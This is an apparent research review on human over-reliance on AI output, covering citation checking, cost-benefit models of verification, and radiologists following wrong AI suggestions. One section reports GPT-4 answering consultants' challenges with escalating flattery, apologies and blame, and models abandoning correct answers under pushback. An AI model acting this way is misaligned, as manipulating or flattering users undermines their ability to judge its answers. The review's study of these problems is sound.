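Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Doubtful readers may check more, as Baier's account predicts, or checking may create doubt; the experiment cannot separate the two. When participants checked random citations, which linked to unrelated pages, the citations no longer raised trust. Participants trusted these answers about as much as answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). Their ratings of the chatbot's next few answers did not fall.

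The Search Arena votes provide a larger but less controlled test. Answers with more citations tended to win. To find out whether relevance mattered, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations and had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it. They then estimated how the number of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations related to the vote. Their statistical model works with the log-odds of winning:

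log(probability that A wins ÷ probability that B wins) = difference in model strength + β × difference in the feature.

Voters rewarded extra citations almost equally whether they supported their claims (β = 0.29) or were irrelevant (β = 0.27). An advantage of one unit on the study's normalised scale multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.34 for supporting citations and about 1.31 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant association with the vote.

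Miroyan and colleagues call the analysis purely correlational. Answers with more citations also tend to make more claims, and voters may have liked the claims rather than the citations. Many of the irrelevant citations were on a related subject, which makes them harder to dismiss than Ding's random pages. Voters did distinguish between types of source, tending to favour answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, and to mark down those that cited Wikipedia, perhaps because its long general articles suited few of the questions.

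The two studies differ on whether five citations are better than one. In Ding's experiment, each participant saw only one condition, while Search Arena showed two answers side by side, making a difference in the number of links easy to see. A professional usually reads one report at a time, as Ding's participants did.

Neither study recruited professionals. A lawyer who looked at a random link would notice that it was not a case, and would probably hold it against the report. But the benefit that Ding and colleagues measured came largely from citation numbers that participants never inspected, and legal knowledge does not help a reader recognize a wrong citation without looking at it. Professionals may even have more reason to trust the numbers, because somebody is normally responsible for each reference in their own literature. This extension of the lay results is plausible, but no experiment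 has tested it yet.

### Questioning the system instead of the source

A professional who doubts an AI answer can ask the system to justify it. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, written by Walsh for MIT's business school, describes a study of what happened when employees of Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, did this with GPT-4. They had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and classified the rhetoric in the model's replies.

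Challenges rarely led to a correction, and the replies typically escalated. After a first question, GPT-4 repeated its recommendation with more statistics and analysis. When a consultant pressed further, it kept its conclusion but added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. Under continued questioning, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, the logic of the case and the working relationship. In one reply, it apologised for "the confusion" and blamed the consultant for not supplying financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* also reports that GPT-4 often supplied unrequested data, in volumes that could overwhelm a user. The consultants' questions thus produced more of the length and sure tone that raised confidence in the lay experiments.

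This is the most direct evidence on professionals, but it has limits. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants, and the 72 may be those who tried to validate the output. The analysis classifies what the model wrote and doesn't measure how often consultants gave in, so it can't be compared with the over-reliance figures from reader studies. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer. He adds that as a business student he might also defend his approach against a professor's expert judgment, especially if the professor used "cheap rhetorical tactics" such as labeling his response.

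In newer tests on factual questions, models did the opposite. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London, in which researchers disputed correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. All 15 models abandoned a significant share of these answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using false claims about climate change, and only one of the three gave way. Since a model may defend a weak recommendation or abandon a correct fact, its reaction to a challenge is weak evidence of whether the original answer was right.

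People may also argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI system argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described AI as having no real opinion or a fixed one, so arguing seemed pointless. The participants were lay people with little at stake. A consultant who has to present the recommendation to a client has a stronger motive to keep arguing, as many of the Boston Consulting Group employees did.

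### Readers who distrust AI references

Experience with AI systems seems to make users more alert. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which uses "fluency" to mean skill in using AI rather than smooth prose, compared conversations by users at different skill levels. Among the least skilled users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, meaning that nothing in the conversation revealed them. Among the most skilled, the share was 22.1%, because these users pushed back and refined the answers. But the most skilled users also had a higher overall failure rate, 64% against 24%. Their rate of invisible failures was therefore about 14%, compared with 21% for the least skilled, a much smaller gap than the one between 22.1% and 85.6%. Skill with AI is also different from professional knowledge, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

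Even people who write about AI for a living have published text it made up. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that the New York Times found several made-up or misattributed quotations in a book about AI and truth, and that a reporter who covered AI lost his job over AI-invented quotations in an article. Two cases don't show how often this happens, but both writers must have known that models fabricate.

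The clearest counterexample to the lay experiments comes from academics. In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight researchers who use AI in their writing, from doctoral students to faculty, in computer science, biology, English and political science. Polished text had not persuaded them to rely on AI references. They reported that models invent papers and attribute findings to the wrong source, and they rarely let a model draft a literature review on its own. "I wish I could trust it, but I can't," said one, who pastes the titles a chatbot supplies into Google Scholar to see whether the papers exist. Others compare the generated summary with the original paper.

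The interviews are few, but they are relevant because these professionals work on exactly the problem of wrong citations. However, the interviews record what volunteers said they do, and nobody tested whether they would find a planted wrong reference. A title search would not reveal some of the faults they described. When a model polished a draft, the text read better, but citations moved from one claim to another and the meaning shifted slightly. Catching these changes requires comparing the text with the source after every revision, which the researchers described as slow and demanding.

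## Why readers do not open the sources

Even the academics who distrusted AI references described checking them as slow and demanding. Professionals who know that some references may be wrong still have to decide whether each one is worth opening, and with 40 references and a deadline, they often decide it is not.

### Checking as a decision

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of verifying an AI system's output against what they expect to gain, and accept the output when verifying doesn't seem worth it. For citations, a short inequality captures the idea. A reader should open the source when

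*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance, as the reader sees it, that the citation is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the fault, *L* is the loss if the fault gets through, and *c* is the verification cost, meaning the time and effort needed to open the source and compare it with the claim.

Suppose checking a citation takes a lawyer ten minutes, worth $25, and catches 90% of wrong citations. Each wrong citation that gets through costs $2,000 to fix. A lawyer who believes that 3% of the citations are wrong expects each check to save 0.03 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $54, and so checks. If the lawyer believes that only 1% are wrong, the expected saving falls to $18, which is less than the time is worth, and the lawyer doesn't check. The break-even error rate is about 1.4%, and few readers know a tool's error rate well enough to say whether it is above or below that.

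Searching for a title is a quicker, cheaper check that might take one minute, or $2.50, but it exposes only invented sources. If one wrong citation in ten is invented, *d* falls to 0.1, and at a *p* of 3% the search is worth $6. That is more than it costs, but a reader who stops there will miss the other nine in ten wrong citations.

### Who bears the loss

The reader's decision depends on how much of *L* the reader expects to bear. When a wrong dose harms a patient or an invented case weakens a client's claim, other people bear much of the loss. An opposing lawyer may also spend hours looking for a judgment that does not exist. If the lawyer in the example bears a quarter of the $2,000, a check at a *p* of 3% is worth $13.50 to the lawyer and $54 to everyone together, so the lawyer skips it even though it is worth making overall.

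Court sanctions and negligence claims move some of the loss back to the person who signs. Conscience does too, because a doctor who cares about the patient counts the patient's harm as their own loss. Hourly billing can change the other side of the inequality by passing *c* to the client.

### What a spot check can miss

Many readers compromise by opening a few references. This catches fewer errors than it seems to, because a long report has many citations that could be wrong. If each of 40 citations independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

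Now suppose that three of the 40 are wrong and the reader opens five at random. The chance of missing all three is

(37/40) × (36/39) × (35/38) × (34/37) × (33/36) ≈ 0.66.

The reader would have to open 21 of the 40 sources for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the three faults. Finding one would be a reason to check the rest, but clean checks are weak evidence that the report is sound. A reader who initially thought the report was equally likely to have three faults or none should lower the chance of three faults only from 50% to 40% after five clean checks.

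Readers seldom choose which citations to check at random. In interviews for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants checked only answers that seemed wrong or strange. That catches obvious errors but not an overruled case quoted accurately. The inequality suggests that readers would do better to start with the citations that the report's conclusion depends on, where *L* is largest.

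### How correct citations lower vigilance

Each correct citation gives the reader a reason to lower *p*. If the lawyer estimates *p* as the share of wrong citations seen so far, starting from one in 20, then 53 more citations, all correct, lower the estimate to one in 73. That is just under the break-even point, so the lawyer stops checking.

The lawyer may be stopping too early. If the true error rate were 2%, each check would still be worth $36, but the lawyer would see 53 correct citations in a row about a third of the time. Once the lawyer stops checking, no new evidence comes in to correct the estimate, and unchecked citations that cause no complaint may even seem like further successes. A good record on famous cases is also a poor guide to obscure ones, where models fabricate more.

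There is little direct evidence for this argument about how trust could build up. The mammography researchers opened with ten correct suggestions, but doing so does not by itself measure how much vigilance falls. Most studies of clicking cover a single session, not months of work with one tool.

### How often people open sources

In everyday searching, people rarely open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults for March 2025. When a page had a Google AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. The count covers only the first three links in each summary, so the true rate may be slightly higher. Most of these searches probably had low stakes, in which case the inequality also predicts few clicks.

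People open sources more often in experiments that ask them to get an answer right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults each answered eight hard factual questions with help from an AI system that was wrong half the time. Four of the system's eight answers included links to real, relevant pages. Participants opened at least one link in 25.8% of those cases, but 189 people never opened any, and 45 opened at least one every time.

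Participants were no more likely to open links when the answer was wrong (25%) than when it was right (27%). When the AI system was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, against 24% for those who didn't, though some of that difference may reflect the kind of person who clicks. People who had opened a relevant source still ended with the wrong answer 63% of the time, which suggests that *d* can be far below the 0.9 in the lawyer's example. A professional reading in their own field would probably do better.

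How often people open sources varies widely with the setting. In a companion study where participants spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked, the rate was 63.8%, perhaps because people are more careful when someone is listening. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) gave hard medical questions to 192 graduates who did not work in medicine, and those who saw a plain AI answer clicked its links in about 56% of trials. Another group saw the same answers with a diagram that split the reasoning into steps and put an uncertainty score on each. This group clicked a link in only 32% of trials and made fewer web searches. The diagram was meant to help people judge the answer, but they apparently used it in place of the sources. One participant saw no need to check because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

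People asked to judge an answer's accuracy may still not open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, but the students clicked them only about 12% of the time. Their satisfaction with most of the systems still averaged above 4 out of 5.

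Readers left most references unopened even before AI wrote them. *When patrons "click" with the library's literature searches* tracked which links users opened in literature searches that a library with medical resources had prepared for them. Users clicked only 10% of the 10,381 links to scholarly papers, compared with 38% of links to UpToDate, a clinical reference that summarises the evidence. People choose what to read from a literature search, so an unopened link does not mean that someone skipped a check. But these users preferred a ready summary to the original paper, and an AI-written report satisfies the same preference.

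### What researchers say they check

*GhostCite* provides the closest evidence on professionals. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers, mostly in AI and computer security, and received 94 valid responses. Of these respondents, 41.5% had copied a formatted reference entry from the internet without checking it (27.7% rarely and 13.8% often). The question was not limited to references from AI tools.

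Thirty respondents had recently reviewed papers for leading conferences, and 76.7% of them did not check references thoroughly. Eighteen skimmed the list and five did not look at it. Twenty-eight looked for important work missing from the references, while ten checked that the cited papers existed. Six had never clicked a reference's identifier to confirm that a paper was real, and only two did so frequently. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the inequality. Twenty-four of the 30 had never suspected a fake reference, so their *p* was low, and 91.5% of all respondents held authors primarily responsible for citations, so reviewers bear little of *L*.

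Checking the citations also took a lot of time. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious citations by hand, roughly 158 per person. These were difficult cases that software had failed to match, and independent reviewers double-checked each one, so an ordinary citation would take less time.

Respondents described themselves as more careful with AI tools. Among the 75 who used them, 86.7% said they always verified an AI-supplied reference even if it looked perfect, though 17.3% had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading it in full. Xu and colleagues suspect that people overstated their diligence, citing the 41.5% who copied entries unchecked. Both answers can be true, since a researcher may confirm that a paper exists and still copy its details carelessly. But without logs of respondents' behavior, the survey is better evidence of what researchers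 consider proper than of how often they check.

### Whether people stop reasoning

Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that many people never consider whether checking an AI system's answer is worth the effort. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the answer with minimal scrutiny, as if it were one's own. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps judging the result.

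Their three experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants, who attempted seven puzzles. Each puzzle had a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that took some thought. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. The table shows the share of puzzles that participants solved in the first and third experiments. The AI columns include puzzles for which participants could have used the chatbot but did not open it.

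| Condition | No AI | AI gave right answers | AI gave wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

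The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. The deadline did not make people consult the chatbot more, and they followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3% with the deadline, 74.6% without). But when Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that people under time pressure were less likely to overrule a wrong answer and then solve the puzzle correctly. In the inequality, the deadline seems to have reduced *d* by leaving those who resisted the chatbot with less chance of finding the right answer themselves.

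In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They overruled 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the ordinary condition. The cost-benefit account predicts this improvement, because payment raises *L* and feedback corrects *p*, but the design cannot separate the two effects. Participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers, and did about 19 percentage points worse with a faulty chatbot than with none.

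Shaw and Nave read this persistence as evidence of surrender, because feedback should have weakened trust based on the chatbot's apparent accuracy. The small stakes could also explain it. If *p* is 50% and a person who thinks the puzzle through solves it 64% of the time, checking is worth 0.5 × 0.64 × $0.20, or about six cents, plus a slightly better chance in the lottery. People who decline to think hard for that amount are not obviously reasoning badly.

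Shaw and Nave also measure surrender indirectly. They count it whenever someone consults the chatbot and adopts its wrong answer, but the puzzles were designed to make those answers tempting. In the first experiment, more than half of the unaided attempts failed. Some participants may have thought about the puzzle, reached the same wrong answer and taken the chatbot's reply as confirmation.

Evidence that effort and stakes change behaviour favours the cost-benefit account. In five maze-solving experiments with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when the explanations were easier to check and when a correct solution paid more. Unlike readers checking a citation, however, these participants had all the evidence on the screen. A quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said they decided whether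 to verify by considering how serious an error would be, while 11% said they never verified.

The confidence results are harder to explain as a calculated risk. Someone who knowingly skips a check should remain aware that the answer could be wrong, but Shaw and Nave's participants were surer of their answers with the chatbot than without it, and in the third experiment they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. When it is time to sign a memo, a lawyer who has decided not to open ten references can tell the supervising partner which ones. The partner gets no such warning if the lawyer has absorbed the memo's conclusions as their own.

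Neither account has been tested on professionals deciding whether to open a citation. The cost-benefit account fits more of the evidence on when people check, provided *p* is treated as the reader's guess, which can be badly wrong. A guess that is too low also limits what penalties can achieve. If a reader believes that one citation in a thousand is wrong, a $25 check is worthwhile only when the loss from a wrong citation exceeds about $27,800. Telling that reader the tool's real error rate, or making the check cheaper, may therefore do more to encourage checking than a larger fine.

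## Radiologists given wrong computer suggestions

In medical imaging, researchers have measured in detail what professionals do with a machine's errors. The machine's mark, score or category appears on the same screen as the image it refers to, so the reader doesn't have to look for the evidence. None of these experiments involves a citation, but they show how professionals respond to a wrong suggestion when they can check it against the image in front of them.

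### A wrong category on a mammogram

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what to do next. Of the 40 computer suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. Later researchers compare their own results with this experiment.

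| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the computer's suggestion was right, so experience made a difference only when it was wrong. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, an account from the Radiological Society of North America. That group still got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

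The gap between the columns does not measure the harm done by bad advice, because Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided readings for comparison. The two columns also cover different mammograms, and the radiologists might have misjudged some of these on their own.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows how much it can matter to compare diagnoses made with AI to those made without it. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI system's prediction in view. The prediction was wrong in 120 of them, and the final diagnosis matched it in 93 of those, an over-reliance rate of 77.5%. But the unaided diagnosis had also been wrong in 81 of the 93. Only the other 12 went from right to wrong, while 477 diagnoses across the whole study went from wrong to right.

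Those 12 are still a large share of the diagnoses that were right without the system. There were at most 39 of these among the 120, so pathologists who had the right answer switched to the wrong one at least 31% of the time.

In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI on 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. Those shares may include errors the readers would have made without the AI. The AI disagreed with the reference answer in only 12% of cases, and with its help, a standard measure of how well readers told normal from abnormal findings rose from 68.9% to 90.0%.

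### Missed cancers and false alarms

Radiologists in an eye-tracking study at the University of Nottingham responded very differently when software marked healthy tissue than when it left a cancer unmarked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, they read the same images with Lunit, a commercial product that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers selected the images so that the software missed the cancer in 14 cases, raised a false alarm in another 14 and was right about the remaining 32.

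Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader clears. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers caught to five or six. On the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers wrongly flagged fewer of them when given the software's suggestions.

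*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone. Only two did so with the software, even though it displayed three marks, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. This may be because readers worried about a shadow found a score of 35% reassuring.

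The radiologists all read the images unaided first, so familiarity with them could also explain some of the gain in specificity. Familiarity can't easily explain the loss in sensitivity, since a second look at the same cancer should help. The radiologists also had little experience with AI support, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, so they did not have much chance to learn what the software tends to miss.

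Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to a less thorough search. When the software had missed the cancer, the readers' eyes paused on the image 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without the software. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why detections fell by nearly half. Some readers probably looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

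Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), had a more favourable result. With AI support, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately, and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding, because concentrating on marked areas saves effort when the marks are right but makes an unmarked cancer easier to miss.

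### How much experience protects

False alarms misled radiologists reading brain scans, but mainly the least experienced. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists each read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) and once without. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark. Both sessions mixed scans with and without the software, so practice is unlikely to explain the results.

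Without the software, three residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience chose "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 ratings of spots that the software falsely marked as aneurysms. With it, they chose that rating only 7 times, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of 9. Three specialist neuroradiologists chose it 19 times out of 30 under both conditions. The residents' trust in the software also helped them find real aneurysms, from 69% on their own to all of them with its help.

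Two radiologists in the study said they would feel legally compelled to follow up a finding the software had marked, even if they doubted it. Software can therefore change a radiologist's recommendation without changing their opinion of the finding.

Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar divide among 20 radiology residents, who read written descriptions of breast images instead of the images. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases. However, the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and trained readers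 can reject errors that large more easily.

Smaller errors also misled senior radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in Milan in which Pesapane and colleagues gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms. Without telling them, the researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice before deciding, the two most experienced followed the altered recommendations in 30.0% of cases, compared with 41.7% for the two least experienced. With only two people in each group, individual differences could explain much of that gap.

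Experience seems to help most when a reader can recognise the specific mistake. Many of the false marks in the brain scans were normal loops or branches of an artery, which a neuroradiologist sees regularly. A mammogram rated one category too high is harder to recognise as a mistake, even for a senior reader.

### Advice before or after the radiologist's own reading

Anchoring means letting a first piece of information pull a later judgment towards it. If an AI suggestion acts as an anchor, radiologists who commit to an answer before seeing it should be less affected. Pesapane and colleagues tested both orders. Radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct reading for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it after giving their own answer.

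The 65 cases may include some that the radiologists would have misjudged anyway, whereas in each of the 61 they gave up a right answer. Deciding first therefore appears to have prevented very few errors in this study.

Veterinary radiologists were much less willing to change their minds. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 of them read X-rays of dogs. Some were assigned to see an AI system's findings alongside the X-rays, and the others saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The eight who decided first judged whether each of 33 findings was present in each of 40 images. After seeing the AI's findings, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI.

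The 11 who saw the AI's findings from the start agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

| Workflow | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Provisional diagnosis first | 94% | 66% |

Across all findings, the two groups were 91% and 90% accurate, so the order had little net effect. It also made little difference for findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

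The display gives better evidence of anchoring because it showed a red triangle beside any finding that the AI scored at 60% or higher. Scores just above and just below 60% mean almost the same thing, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at that threshold reflects the triangle's influence. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who decided before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%.

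The Milan radiologists may have switched more readily than the veterinary radiologists because neighbouring categories are often hard to tell apart, while the veterinary radiologists had to change a yes to a no, or the reverse.

### Heatmaps, boxes and written reasons

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced an AI system's output. With heatmaps, the Milan radiologists followed altered advice in 17.8% of cases when it came first and switched to it in 17.2% when it came second, about half the earlier rates. But the heatmaps came in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the images or the system. When the altered advice came first, the odds of following it fell by 62% based on the raw counts, or 44% in the researchers' adjusted estimate.

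In a larger 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues found no clear benefit from explanations. They gave several hundred clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the clinicians were 73% accurate on their own and 61.7% with a systematically biased AI model. Adding image-based explanations to the biased output did not significantly improve accuracy, which was 63.9%. A hospital clinician may be less able than a breast radiologist to see that an explanation highlights the wrong tissue.

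Explanations can also increase trust in wrong advice. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. One highlighted an area of the image, and the other showed similar images from past patients. The 220 participants (132 of them radiologists, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*) trusted the first kind more, whether or not the advice was right. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing.

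Written reasons have a similar effect. Song and colleagues gave ten readers a language model's suggested diagnoses, with its reasons, for 100 chest-imaging cases. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that when the reasoning was better, readers rejected fewer correct suggestions but accepted more wrong ones. In one case, the model named the wrong tumour but described the scan persuasively, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

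### Radiologists who overrule the machine

Radiologists can be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, randomly assigned either an AI system or a radiologist as the first reader, then showed the first reader's marks to a radiologist acting as the second reader. When first opinions were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI. When second readers knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person, their correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1%.

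The second readers had good reason to doubt this system. They had read a one-page summary of its performance and common failures, and it cleared only 71.5% of healthy cases, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists who read first. Their extra scrutiny did not fully make up for the AI's false alarms, and final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist did.

The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had marked. Across both kinds of first reader, they corrected false alarms more often than missed cancers, reversing 193 of 394 false alarms and catching 20 of 52 missed cancers. Like the Nottingham readers, they found it harder to correct an error when nothing on the screen drew attention to it.

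*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Gaube and colleagues used advice written entirely by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label, and the study found no difference between the two. The label may matter less than what readers know about the adviser's mistakes, which Sossavi and colleagues had described to their readers.

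Radiologists can be very accurate when they overrule software. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the software 86 times and were right 76 times. This count excludes errors that the majority accepted, so it doesn't measure how often radiologists failed to object.

### Planted errors and everyday reading

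Most of these experiments had few readers and many errors. Half of the mammograms in the Milan study showed cancer, and the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms in the Nottingham study. Readers may be more suspicious than they would be at work because errors are frequent, but they may also be less careful because there is no real patient, so the rates don't apply to ordinary practice.

A high proportion of false alarms can be realistic, however. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, roughly nine in ten of typical software's marks will be false. Radiologists who use such software every day get plenty of practice rejecting its marks but may get little practice noticing what it misses.

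Another experiment, with pathology professionals, produced a figure of about 7%, much lower than the Milan study's 36.1%. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) covers 560 AI-assisted estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. In 67 of them, participants followed the AI to the other side of a 25% threshold from their own independent judgment. This corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right, whereas the Milan figure is a share of wrong recommendations only.

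Time pressure did not significantly change how often these errors occurred. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a fuller account of this work, suggests that time pressure may have made the errors worse, because participants moved further towards the AI's wrong estimate when they were short of time. This finding is tentative because there were so few such errors.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines hospital records from five years of routine work with software that detects blood clots in the lungs. Disagreement between the radiologists and the software fell sharply in the first two years and then levelled off, although individual radiologists continued to differ widely. The researchers suggest growing over-reliance as one possible cause. Radiologists may also have learned when the software was reliable, and the trend alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

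### From an image to a report with references

These experiments differ from written reports most in how much effort checking takes. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* measured checking on chest X-rays by counting how often a reader's gaze moved between the AI's output and the image. That movement takes a fraction of a second, whereas checking a citation can take minutes. The Nottingham readers had the whole image in front of them and still missed more cancers with the software, so easy access to the evidence does not guarantee a careful check. Readers of reports presumably check less often when the evidence is harder to reach, but no imaging experiment measures how much less.

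Once the reader has opened the source, a citation can be easier to judge than a mark on an image. An ophthalmology study is obviously the wrong source for a claim about a vaccine's effectiveness, but a faint shadow on a mammogram can remain ambiguous however long a radiologist looks at it. So *d* in the earlier inequality, the chance that a check reveals the fault, may be higher for some wrong citations.

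Professional experience probably helps less in spotting wrong citations than in spotting wrong readings of images. A neuroradiologist can reject a computer's mistaken aneurysm suggestion because they recognize a normal loop of artery, but even a senior lawyer has no such cue when a report cites a case they don't know.

The closest parallel to software leaving a cancer unmarked is a legal memo omitting a controlling case. A lawyer could verify every citation in the memo without discovering the omission.

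## Clinicians using AI-written answers and drafts

Radiologists in the imaging experiments could check a machine's suggestion against the scan, but a doctor who asks a chatbot how to treat a difficult case gets several paragraphs of advice and a list of papers, many of them unfamiliar. Researchers have seldom tested what clinicians do when those references are wrong. More often, they have planted wrong diagnoses in AI answers, or errors in drafts for doctors to edit and send.

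### Ratings of answers with invented references

The closest thing to a direct test comes from a teaching hospital in southern Israel. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians from different specialties for real questions about patients whose treatment was hard to decide. None of the five had formal training with language models.

In the first stage, each physician asked three AI systems five questions, knowing which system was answering. Two were general OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. The third was OpenEvidence, the clinical tool for which Lotan and colleagues confirmed no fabricated references. The physicians could ask each system up to ten questions about a case before rating the answer.

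In the second, blinded stage, each physician submitted five new questions and received four answers to each. Trained researchers obtained three of the answers from the same AI systems and wrote the fourth themselves after searching the literature by hand. They gave all four the same layout, length and style. The physicians knew that a person had written one of the answers, but not which one.

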